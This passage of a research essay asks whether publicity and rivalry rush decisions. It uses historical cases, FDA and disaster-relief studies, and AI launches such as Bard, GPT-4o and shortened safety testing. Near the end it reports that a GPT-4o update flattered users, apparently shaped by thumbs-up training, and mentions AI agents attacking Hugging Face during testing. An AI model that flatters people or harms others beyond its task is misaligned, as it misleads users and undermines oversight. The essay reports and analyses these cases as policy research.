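Rivalry can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it outpaces safety progress. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. It does so even without a government order, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Public statements could matter most in this middle range. When several AI executives backed calls to slow down in September 2026, they may have changed what their rivals expected of them.

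At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so", he replied. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which firms can stop permanently. In the model, the race ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

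This can hold alongside Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different facts. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, while one who learns that a rival has stopped can stop more safely. News coverage can supply either kind of information.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of the researchers' two predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect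 their choices.

Instead, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the evidence is tentative. Still, participants reacted to a rival without any pressure from the press or public.

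### Britain's naval scare, 1909

Outside the laboratory, decision-makers often learn about rivals from the same reports as everyone else, and voters who read those reports may demand a response. Rivalry can then affect decisions through publicity, as in Britain's well-documented argument over battleships in 1909.

Britain measured its naval strength in dreadnoughts (a new type of heavily armed battleship) and similar battle cruisers, and aimed to have more of them than the next two naval powers combined. In 1908 a German law raised the country's building rate from three of these ships a year to four, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). That autumn the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, received reports that Germany had also ordered some of the next year's ships early.

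Seligmann (2010) traced those reports in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. A Berlin newspaper printed the story on 13 October 1908, and Britain's naval attaché in the city confirmed it. In early 1909 Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms company Vickers, went to a shipyard in Danzig. When the yard refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a large battleship had begun.

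The Admiralty had expected Germany to have at most 13 of the new ships by spring 1912. It now predicted 17 and feared 21, while Britain would have 18. On 15 January 1909 the navy's senior admirals signed a statement demanding a response, and they let the government know they would resign if it ignored them. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then ministers who wanted to limit spending, thought four new ships would be enough.

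The public campaign reached its height later. On 16 March Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, asked Parliament for four ships and for permission to order four more if necessary. He admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, and The Spectator (1909) called the government's forecasts "confused" and "tentative". According to The Spectator, Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, calculated that Germany could have 13 of the ships by December 1910 to Britain's ten. Campaigners took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In July McKenna told Parliament that the government would build all eight.

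By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten of the large warships known as dreadnoughts. In March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, admitted that he had promised two contracts in advance, but said he had done so only to get a better price. Hansard (1910), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives the official completion date for both ships as 8 April 1912. That was about three years after the normal contract date, and neither ship entered service early. Technical readiness set the German dates, rather than Tirpitz's promises or the fears of British newspapers. German shipyards needed 36 to 40 months to build a dreadnought, and late deliveries of armour plate held them up.

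The British decision is harder to explain. Germany had increased its building rate by law and promised two ships some months early. The Admiralty's experts then overestimated how fast German yards could work. They made that mistake in private, before the campaign reached its height, so the newspapers did not cause it. Seligmann argues that the admirals sincerely believed their figures and were not simply using a public panic to get more money.

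The campaign may have turned the four optional ships into definite orders. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships, the economisers had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. If the government would have ordered six without the campaign, public pressure added two. But McKenna and the head of the navy, Admiral Fisher, had themselves moved from six to eight, and in July McKenna also cited new battleship plans in Austria and Italy. So the campaign could have added anywhere from zero to four ships.

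Cesario (2016), in a dissertation on British enthusiasm for the navy, found that naval professionals, journalists and politicians had been deliberately building a movement for a strong fleet since 1884. Newspaper readers were therefore ready to demand ships before they heard about the yard in Danzig. Some of those who raised the alarm also had money at stake. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, had been warning the Admiralty about Germany's gun-making capacity since 1906, and one officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

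Over a longer period, money mattered more than the panic. Britain raised taxes to pay for its ships, while Germany struggled to find the revenue. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online. Britain would still have been well ahead without the four ships that the campaign may have added.

### Vanguard after Sputnik

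The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States had been planning its own satellite since 1955 under a programme called Vanguard. Its engineers intended to test the rocket several times before launching a fully equipped satellite in March 1958. One of those tests, due in December, would be the first with all three stages working. The rocket would carry a small sphere weighing about 1.5 kilograms, and getting it into orbit would be a bonus.

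On 9 October President Eisenhower publicly described this schedule. He called the December flight a test, but the press and public treated it as America's reply to Sputnik. Reporters gathered at Cape Canaveral in Florida. On 6 December the rocket rose about a metre, lost thrust, fell back onto the launch pad and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

The Soviet launch made the test important, and the coverage turned a likely setback into a public humiliation. Neither seems to have brought the test forward, since Eisenhower was describing an existing plan. New rockets often failed on early flights, and this one might well have exploded in December even if nobody had been watching. The case is therefore weak evidence that publicity hurried a programme into failure. But publicity made the failure much more harmful, because it damaged the country's reputation on top of the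 loss of a rocket and some time.

Another date did move, that of the US Army's first satellite launch. The Army had a rocket that could probably reach orbit, but the government had chosen Vanguard instead. On 8 November, five days after the Soviet Union launched a second satellite with a dog aboard, the Pentagon told the Army to prepare a launch. The Army put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958. Without the Sputniks, the Army would almost certainly not have launched a satellite that winter.

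Public alarm probably accounted for much of the hurry behind the change, since Eisenhower seemed calm about the first Sputnik. He told reporters on 9 October that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, had told him that the Soviets had done the United States a favour by establishing that satellites could fly over other countries. But the second Sputnik weighed about half a ton, far more than Vanguard could lift, and may have worried officials for military reasons. The Army had also been asking for permission since before the first Sputnik.

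### Separating rivalry from publicity

In 1909 and 1957 a rival acted, the public became alarmed and the government responded. Because the rival's action and the alarm both came before the response, these cases cannot be used to separate their effects. Cases in which only one was present would be more useful.

If companies change their dates after a rival launch that hardly anyone reports, such as a product sold only to businesses or one released on the day of an election, they are probably responding to the rival. Publicity is the better explanation if they change dates after a burst of criticism when no rival has launched anything, perhaps because a joke spread online or a missed deadline had its anniversary.

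The comparison has to be between rivals' launches of similar importance, because most launches that get no coverage are minor, and a company might ignore them even if it paid no attention to the press. Companies may also hear about a rival's plans before the public does, and change their dates before there is any coverage.

It also matters whether the coverage gave decision-makers new information. The Berlin newspaper's 1908 report gave the Admiralty information about its rival, Germany, so a response to the report was largely a response to Germany. Editorials about American humiliation in October 1957 gave Eisenhower almost no information about Soviet rockets that he could not get from his own officials. If those editorials changed his decision, they did so by putting pressure on him. AI companies know little about each other's unreleased work, so they are more likely than Eisenhower was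 to learn something new from news reports.

Developers sometimes compete for publicity itself. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 AI models on Hugging Face that developers had adapted from other people's models. Models received fewer "likes" from users when they were released longer after the original model or in the same week as many competitors. The estimated differences were small, at about 3% fewer likes for each additional month and between 4% and 5% fewer for twice as many competing releases that week. Likes measure popularity, not quality or safety, and the study does not show that developers hurried to get them. But a developer who did hurry for likes would be responding to both rivals and public attention, and comparing release dates could not separate the two.

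## Statistical evidence on whether publicity moves decisions and does harm

The four views differ on whether publicity changes the date of a decision, whether any such change does harm, whether publicity pushes AI developers to release sooner or later, and whether an organisation can protect its decisions from it. For instance, people who think criticism hurries programmes into failure and people who think it corrects harmful delay agree that it brings dates forward, but disagree about whether this does harm.

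Bull Run and Challenger cannot settle even whether publicity moves dates, because each happened once and nobody can observe what would have happened with less press coverage. Statistical studies address this problem by comparing hundreds or thousands of similar decisions that received different amounts of attention. Researchers have mainly studied governments, which keep dated records of their decisions, and have focused on whether publicity changes those decisions and whether the changes do harm.

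### Press coverage and the speed of drug approval

In 2002, Carpenter analysed how long the FDA took to review 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The agency finished sooner when a drug treated a disease that received more media coverage, even after he controlled for many clinical factors. It also moved faster when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money. The party in control of Congress or the White House made no apparent difference. Carpenter concluded that politics influenced the agency mainly through patient groups and the media, which showed it what diseases people cared about.

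Carpenter argued that the FDA was not simply favouring drugs with large markets. If it were, he told the Harvard Gazette (2002), it should have approved Viagra 20 to 50 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough treatment for a rare leukaemia. But the same research found quicker approval of drugs for diseases that kept patients in hospital longer, which is a good reason for speed regardless of press coverage. Journalists also write more about serious diseases. Carpenter could control for measurable severity, but not for everything that makes a disease seem urgent to both an editor and a drug reviewer.

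Press coverage could also accompany a fast review without causing it. When a drug does well in trials, reporters have a reason to write about the disease, and the FDA has a reason to approve the drug quickly.

Staffing also affected speed. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications over almost the same years and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff at the FDA. That rate cannot hold indefinitely, because the agency's drug centre grew by about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005, which would imply a cut of nearly four years, longer than many reviews had originally taken. Some of the apparent effect is probably due to other changes in the same period. Still, money for reviewers is a strong alternative to publicity as an explanation of why reviews got faster over time, though it explains less well why the FDA approved drugs for one disease faster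 than for another in the same year.

*The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (2013), by Moshe Maor and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, examines enforcement instead of approval. It relates media coverage of the FDA to the time the agency took over enforcement decisions, and finds that the pace varied with the threat to the agency's reputation. This extends Carpenter's finding to decisions that no patients are eagerly awaiting. The study has a similar weakness to Carpenter's, since a scandal over an unsafe product both embarrasses a regulator and gives it evidence of a problem.

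### Disaster relief and competing news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no aid. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled the victims to American aid.

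In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined whether news coverage affects relief decisions, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The U.S. office for foreign disasters gave relief after 19% of them, and the main networks' evening news covered about 10%.

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. That gap does not by itself show that coverage led to relief, because a severe earthquake attracts both coverage and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may tip off reporters. When Eisensee and Strömberg adjusted for the numbers of people killed and affected, the gap fell to between 13 and 16 points. Some of the remaining gap could still reflect suffering that those numbers did not measure.

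Competing news helps separate the effect of coverage from the effect of severity. An earthquake in Peru is no less severe because the Olympics are on. If disasters during the Games receive less relief than similar disasters at other times, the most likely reason is that sport took their place in a half-hour news bulletin. Economists call the Games an instrumental variable here because they change the suspected cause (coverage) and affect the result (relief) only through that cause. Comparing these disasters provides many cases in which publicity varied but the need for a decision did not.

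Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics and a broader measure they called news pressure, the minutes that bulletins gave to their top three stories. On the day in October 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three filled sixteen and a half minutes, the most that year.

An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. If relief fell only because coverage fell, about three of every four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief, an effect of 75 points. The Olympics reduced coverage by 5 points and relief by 6, which taken literally would mean that more disasters lost relief than lost coverage. A fuller calculation using both news pressure and the Olympics gave an effect of about 68 points, though the true figure could be as low as 20.

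The 68 points apply only to marginal disasters, which television covers when there is little other news. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to receive relief whether or not television covered it, and many small floods would have received none either way. Eisensee and Strömberg thought the average effect of coverage across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

Two checks by Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that news coverage affects disaster relief, even though big events could also distract officials. When they dropped four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, the link with relief was just as strong. When they removed the third of each year's disasters that competed with the most other news, a quieter news period still raised the chance of both coverage and relief for the rest. Apart from the coverage, an ambassador has no obvious reason to be more generous when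 there is little other news.

These results are also evidence of distortion. If two equally bad disasters lead to different aid decisions because of the sports calendar, at least one decision is wrong, though the study cannot show whether aid was wasted in one case or wrongly withheld in the other. Television news also covered some types of disaster more readily than others, which made the distortion worse. To have the same chance of coverage as a volcano, a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still received more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

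But the decision to send relief was easy to influence. Until 2002, a disaster declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000, and Washington could approve more. Few people would criticise an official for sending aid. The study also measured only whether relief came, not how soon. It is strong evidence that coverage can change a decision, but weak evidence of how much coverage would affect an expensive and risky one.

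### Military operations and the news calendar

Officials who fear bad publicity may try to avoid it instead of changing what they do. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compared daily records of attacks by both sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011 with a measure of how crowded American television news was. Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed and injured more people, on the day before other stories dominated the news. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

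Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news as a source of variation in the coverage that officials saw, while Durante and Zhuravskaya used it to test whether officials anticipated such news. Because officials can't time an operation to an event they don't expect, Durante and Zhuravskaya listed events that could be found in a calendar beforehand. According to VoxEU's *Conflict, the media, and public opinion*, these included American elections, presidential primaries, inaugurations and sporting events. Israeli attacks clustered before the predictable events but not before the unpredictable ones.

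The pattern held for attacks with heavy weapons, which carry a higher risk of killing civilians, and for operations that could be postponed with little loss. The choice of the following day also makes sense, because Durante and Zhuravskaya's comparison of news content found that reports broadcast a day after an attack were much more likely to show funerals and interview the victims' relatives. They estimated that Israeli planners would call off an operation of marginal value for the day if they expected bad coverage in the top fifth by length.

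Elections and inaugurations also occupy American politicians, who might otherwise telephone the Israeli government to complain, so the planners may have had politicians in mind as well as the press. The study concerns the choice of day, and does not show that publicity prevented any attack or caused an operation to go ahead less well prepared. Moving an attack to another day could leave the public less well informed without reducing the number of deaths.

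### Approvals just before a deadline

Evidence on harm comes mostly from deadlines. Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for a promise to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. In 1997 the limit for standard drugs fell to ten months.

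Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth after the limit changed. Few explanations other than the deadline could account for this shift.

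Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the hurried approvals were worse. They reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later developed severe safety problems, against 3% of others. They counted a problem as severe if the FDA added a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, or if the drug left the market. The FDA then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had missed many as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

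Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings mattered a lot. If the drugs near the deadline had done as well as the rest, about four of them would have had severe problems. The case for harm was therefore based on roughly nine extra drugs with severe problems over 13 years.

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others in a sample of 337. They controlled for disease, year, company experience and priority status. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

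| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company discontinues a form of the drug | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Odds differ from probabilities. If 5% of ordinary drugs later received a boxed warning, 3.3 times the odds would mean that about 15% of the near-deadline ones did. The range for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the problem could be modest or very serious.

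Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage occurred in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and decide whether to consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A rushed review can make a drug more dangerous even if the FDA was right to approve it, because a doctor who reads a poor label may prescribe the wrong dose.

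Economists with access to the FDA's records disputed the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 paper contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Once they had corrected these, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 figures, knew the data well and was also defending his employer. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen most of these later problems from the data they had. If so, another month of review would have prevented few of them, just as extra testing does not help in the stopping model when the test cannot detect the flaw.

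Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is weaker evidence against Carpenter than it looks, because the law brought new reviewers as well as deadlines, and better reviews early in the process could have offset worse ones at the end. Another group, led by Nicholas Downing, found support for Carpenter. According to Patient Care Online, they followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 had a later safety event, and approval near a deadline was again associated with more of these events. Many of these drugs would also have been in Carpenter's data, so the two findings are not fully independent.

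Deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. They probably also made some approvals less safe, but the size of that effect is disputed, and fair readings of the evidence range from a very small increase in risk to a tripling.

Even a tripling would not show the effect of publicity, because a deadline is only a proxy for it. As Carpenter said, the FDA feared criticism if it missed a deadline, but missing too many would also have put at risk tens of millions of dollars in fees and the reviewer salaries they funded. The deadline studies cannot separate these two fears. They also did not test whether the drugs with the most press attention turned out worse. Researchers could test this, since Carpenter's earlier work on media coverage and the later work on safety concern the same agency in overlapping years. Without such a test, it remains possible that press coverage gets a drug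 reviewed sooner without making the review less careful.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Officials also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals since 1980 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly through the year. Approvals also bunched in the last third of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

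The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved in other months, though for American drugs the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. December drugs did even worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month.

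Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest, so regulators did not seem to be saving hard cases for the end of the year. Among American drugs, only those that the FDA actually approved in December had more adverse effects. Those whose normal review period would have ended in December did not, which counts against the idea that companies timed their applications to get a hasty December review.

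Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, because widely used drugs generate more of them and doctors report suspected, not proven, effects. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States after allowing for the size of each drug's market. They estimated that hurried approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in America and Europe. The lower figure is more an illustration of scale than a count. It comes from multiplying 77 drugs approved each December by 1,200 reports per drug, taking a fifth of the total as excess, and assuming that 7.6% of the excess reports were deaths caused by the hurry.

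They also could not say whether the rush did harm overall, because they had no measure of how many patients benefited from getting a drug earlier. And if regulators are too cautious for the rest of the year, less careful reviews in December might be closer to the right standard, though the time of year would still be a strange basis for deciding which drugs get a lighter review.

This study is mixed evidence for the argument about publicity. It suggests that hurry can make decisions worse, which is a premise of the first view, but these officials hurried without any newspaper complaining that a particular drug was late. Cohen and colleagues do suggest that praise for the number of drugs approved may explain why hurried officials approve more often than they reject. However, the FDA reports its output for a financial year ending in September, so if officials were chasing that total, the surge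 should have come then. Industry analysts often count new drugs by calendar year, so a wish for a good annual figure may have contributed to the surge in December, but it could hardly explain the one in the week before Thanksgiving.

### Competition among scientists

In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied how rivalry hurried biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive suits this kind of study because it records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the result, and it scores each structure on objective measures such as how well the proposed shape fits the data.

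Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone had solved its structure. Proteins that looked more important attracted more competing teams, and scientists solved their structures faster but at lower quality. A team that takes time to refine its work risks a rival publishing first, so the structures that matter most to other researchers tend to be the most rushed.

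Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were just harder to solve by looking at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker, which suggests that the race to publish lowered quality, rather than the difficulty of the proteins. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. But other scientists got the rushed structures sooner, and a rough model of an important protein may be useful.

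This study is better evidence about rivalry than about public pressure. The scientists wanted recognition from colleagues and editors, and most of them were never asked by a reporter why a protein was late. But credit for being first is a form of publicity, and the study shows that people accepted lower quality to get it even though nobody had ordered them to hurry.

### From public agencies to AI companies

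These studies were possible because outsiders could look up the decisions. Anyone can find out when the FDA received an application, when the deadline fell and when the agency approved the drug. AI companies rarely publish the date a model finished training, the planned release date or the results of tests along the way. Without the planned date, researchers cannot tell whether a release was late, let alone what delayed it.

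A similar study of AI would also have a small sample. Carpenter and colleagues had 337 drugs from 15 years of approvals, and their estimate of the increase in the odds of withdrawal still ranged from 1.5 to 32 times. The leading AI companies release far fewer major models, and models from 2023 and 2026 have much less in common than two heart drugs do. AI also has no equivalent of a drug's boxed warning to use as a measure of harm. A researcher could count reported incidents, but a popular model will have more of them because more people use it, just as a popular drug has more recorded side effects.

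Eisensee and Strömberg's finding about marginal cases is probably the one that best applies to AI releases. Coverage mattered for disasters that officials could have decided either way, so it should matter most for a model that only just passes or fails its tests. GPT-6.1 Astra, which Altman described as slightly worse on some safety evaluations, may have been such a model. The size of the effect does not apply to AI releases, because an ambassador could earn goodwill with $25,000 of someone else's money, while a company that delays its main product may lose sales every day. The same amount of criticism might therefore affect a model's release less than it affected disaster relief. On the other hand, a company that depends on public attention to sell the model might respond to criticism more than any ambassador would.

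An announced launch date resembles an FDA deadline, but a company forfeits no fees by missing it, so embarrassment is probably a larger part of the penalty. If enough launch dates were on record, researchers could compare models released on an announced date with models that had none, to see which group developers more often had to patch or restrict soon after release. They would have to allow for the possibility that companies announce dates only for models they already trust.

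Durante and Zhuravskaya's method requires only the dates of public actions and a calendar of predictable news, so it works without internal records. It could show whether AI companies publish disappointing test results or accident reports just before elections and big sporting events. Launches would be harder to interpret because a company usually wants people to notice them. A company that avoids launching during the Olympics is probably seeking publicity.

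## Pressure to release AI models sooner

AI companies rarely publish their planned release dates, so evidence that they rushed a model comes mostly from staff, outside testers and the order of events. This evidence is often enough to show that a launch was rushed, but it less reliably shows whether the company was reacting to the press, a rival or its own customers.

### Google's announcement of Bard, 2023

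When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar language model, LaMDA, but had let only a limited number of people try it. Fear of bad publicity was one reason. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's.

ChatGPT reportedly triggered a "code red" at Google because it threatened the company's search engine (Fortune, 2023). Quartz reported that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, and that Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Hsiao took on the project in December, so the 100 days would end in March.

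Journalists were meanwhile describing Google as having fallen behind. O'Brien's *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (2023), an Associated Press story of 1 February, is typical. Five days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.

Google announced its chatbot Bard the day before an event held by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. After reporters noticed the error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. One employee wrote on an internal forum that rushing Bard out "in a panic" had "validated the market's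 fear about us", according to Business Insider.

It is uncertain how much earlier Bard appeared than it otherwise would have. According to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, some reports had expected a launch in May, and nobody outside Google knows whether the company changed its plans. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready to be a product. Bard opened to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March. If Google would otherwise have waited for its developer conference in May, it brought the announcement forward by about three months and the release by about seven weeks.

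The hurry may also have weakened Google's safety review. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited experimental launch with added safeguards.

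The coverage in early February cannot have caused the 100-day deadline, which Google had set weeks before. Earlier articles might have contributed, but Google had a strong commercial reason to act anyway, because people could start asking ChatGPT the questions they had been typing into Google. Press coverage more plausibly affected the decision to announce Bard on 6 February, six weeks before the public could use it. Users could still try ChatGPT in the meantime, but announcing Bard early could stop reporters and investors from saying that Google had no competing product.

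### The GPT-4o launch, 2024

The following year, OpenAI did something similar to what Google had done. On 13 May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference, it presented GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. Staff told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

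OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. An employee who worked on the tests said the team had completed them but should not rush the process that way again. The Wall Street Journal later reported that testers had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its published assessment that August, OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium, the highest level at which it could release a model under its own rules.

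OpenAI announced the GPT-4o event only a few days in advance, so outsiders had little reason to call the model late. The pressure came from executives who wanted to launch before Google. A one-day lead adds almost nothing to sales, since few people choose a chatbot that quickly, but it matters much more for press coverage. If the reports are right, OpenAI shortened its tests partly to win attention that Google would otherwise have had. With another week of testing, it would have lost some headlines but probably few customers.

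So publicity played a part in the decision, but complaints about delay did not. Similarly, protein scientists racing each other published lower-quality structures to get credit for being first.

### Shorter testing in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that eight people who tested OpenAI's models, some on its staff and some from outside, said they had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). They had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One person testing o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, called the change "reckless".

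The testers attributed the hurry to competition, especially from companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. They did not mention press criticism. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

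Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse. A program that sends a model thousands of dangerous questions may finish in a night what once took a team several weeks. But with GPT-4, testers found some worrying abilities only after two months. Knowing where to look might help them find the same abilities faster in a later model, but it helps less with abilities nobody has seen before. The testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, which makes the results less reliable however long the testing lasts.

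When o3 came out, METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. It thought more effort might have revealed greater abilities. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR made the statement under its own name, even though it depended on OpenAI for access.

Testers were still short of time in the summer of 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after the Hugging Face break-in, some testers said they had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They were also short of computing power, and several groups often had to share one connection that limited how many questions they could send to a model. Under these limits, a test that would take a week with unlimited access might take more than a month. Lawrence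 Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

It is unclear whether testing time fell between 2025 and 2026, because the reports come from people with different kinds of access. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks for safety work that summer, so its testing did not get steadily shorter. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, argued that a longer wait before launch would not prevent all of the danger, because a model can do harm inside the company while it is still in training or testing. OpenAI's agents had just done that when they attacked Hugging Face.

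Rivals also continued to affect launches. In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and launched GPT-5.2 later that month. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini. Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week.

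### Users, flattery and GPT-4o

Unlike journalists, users pay for the product, and they know things about it that the company may not. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. Users posted examples, including some of it praising obviously terrible ideas. Altman agreed that the model had become annoying, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

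OpenAI said in May that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged flattery. So users had pushed OpenAI towards flattery by approving of individual answers, then away from it by objecting in public.

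The complaints led OpenAI to correct a mistake that the tests had missed. OpenAI might have noticed the problem without the complaints, but it had just approved the update and had no plan to remove it. Withdrawing the update required no new model, since the previous version still worked.

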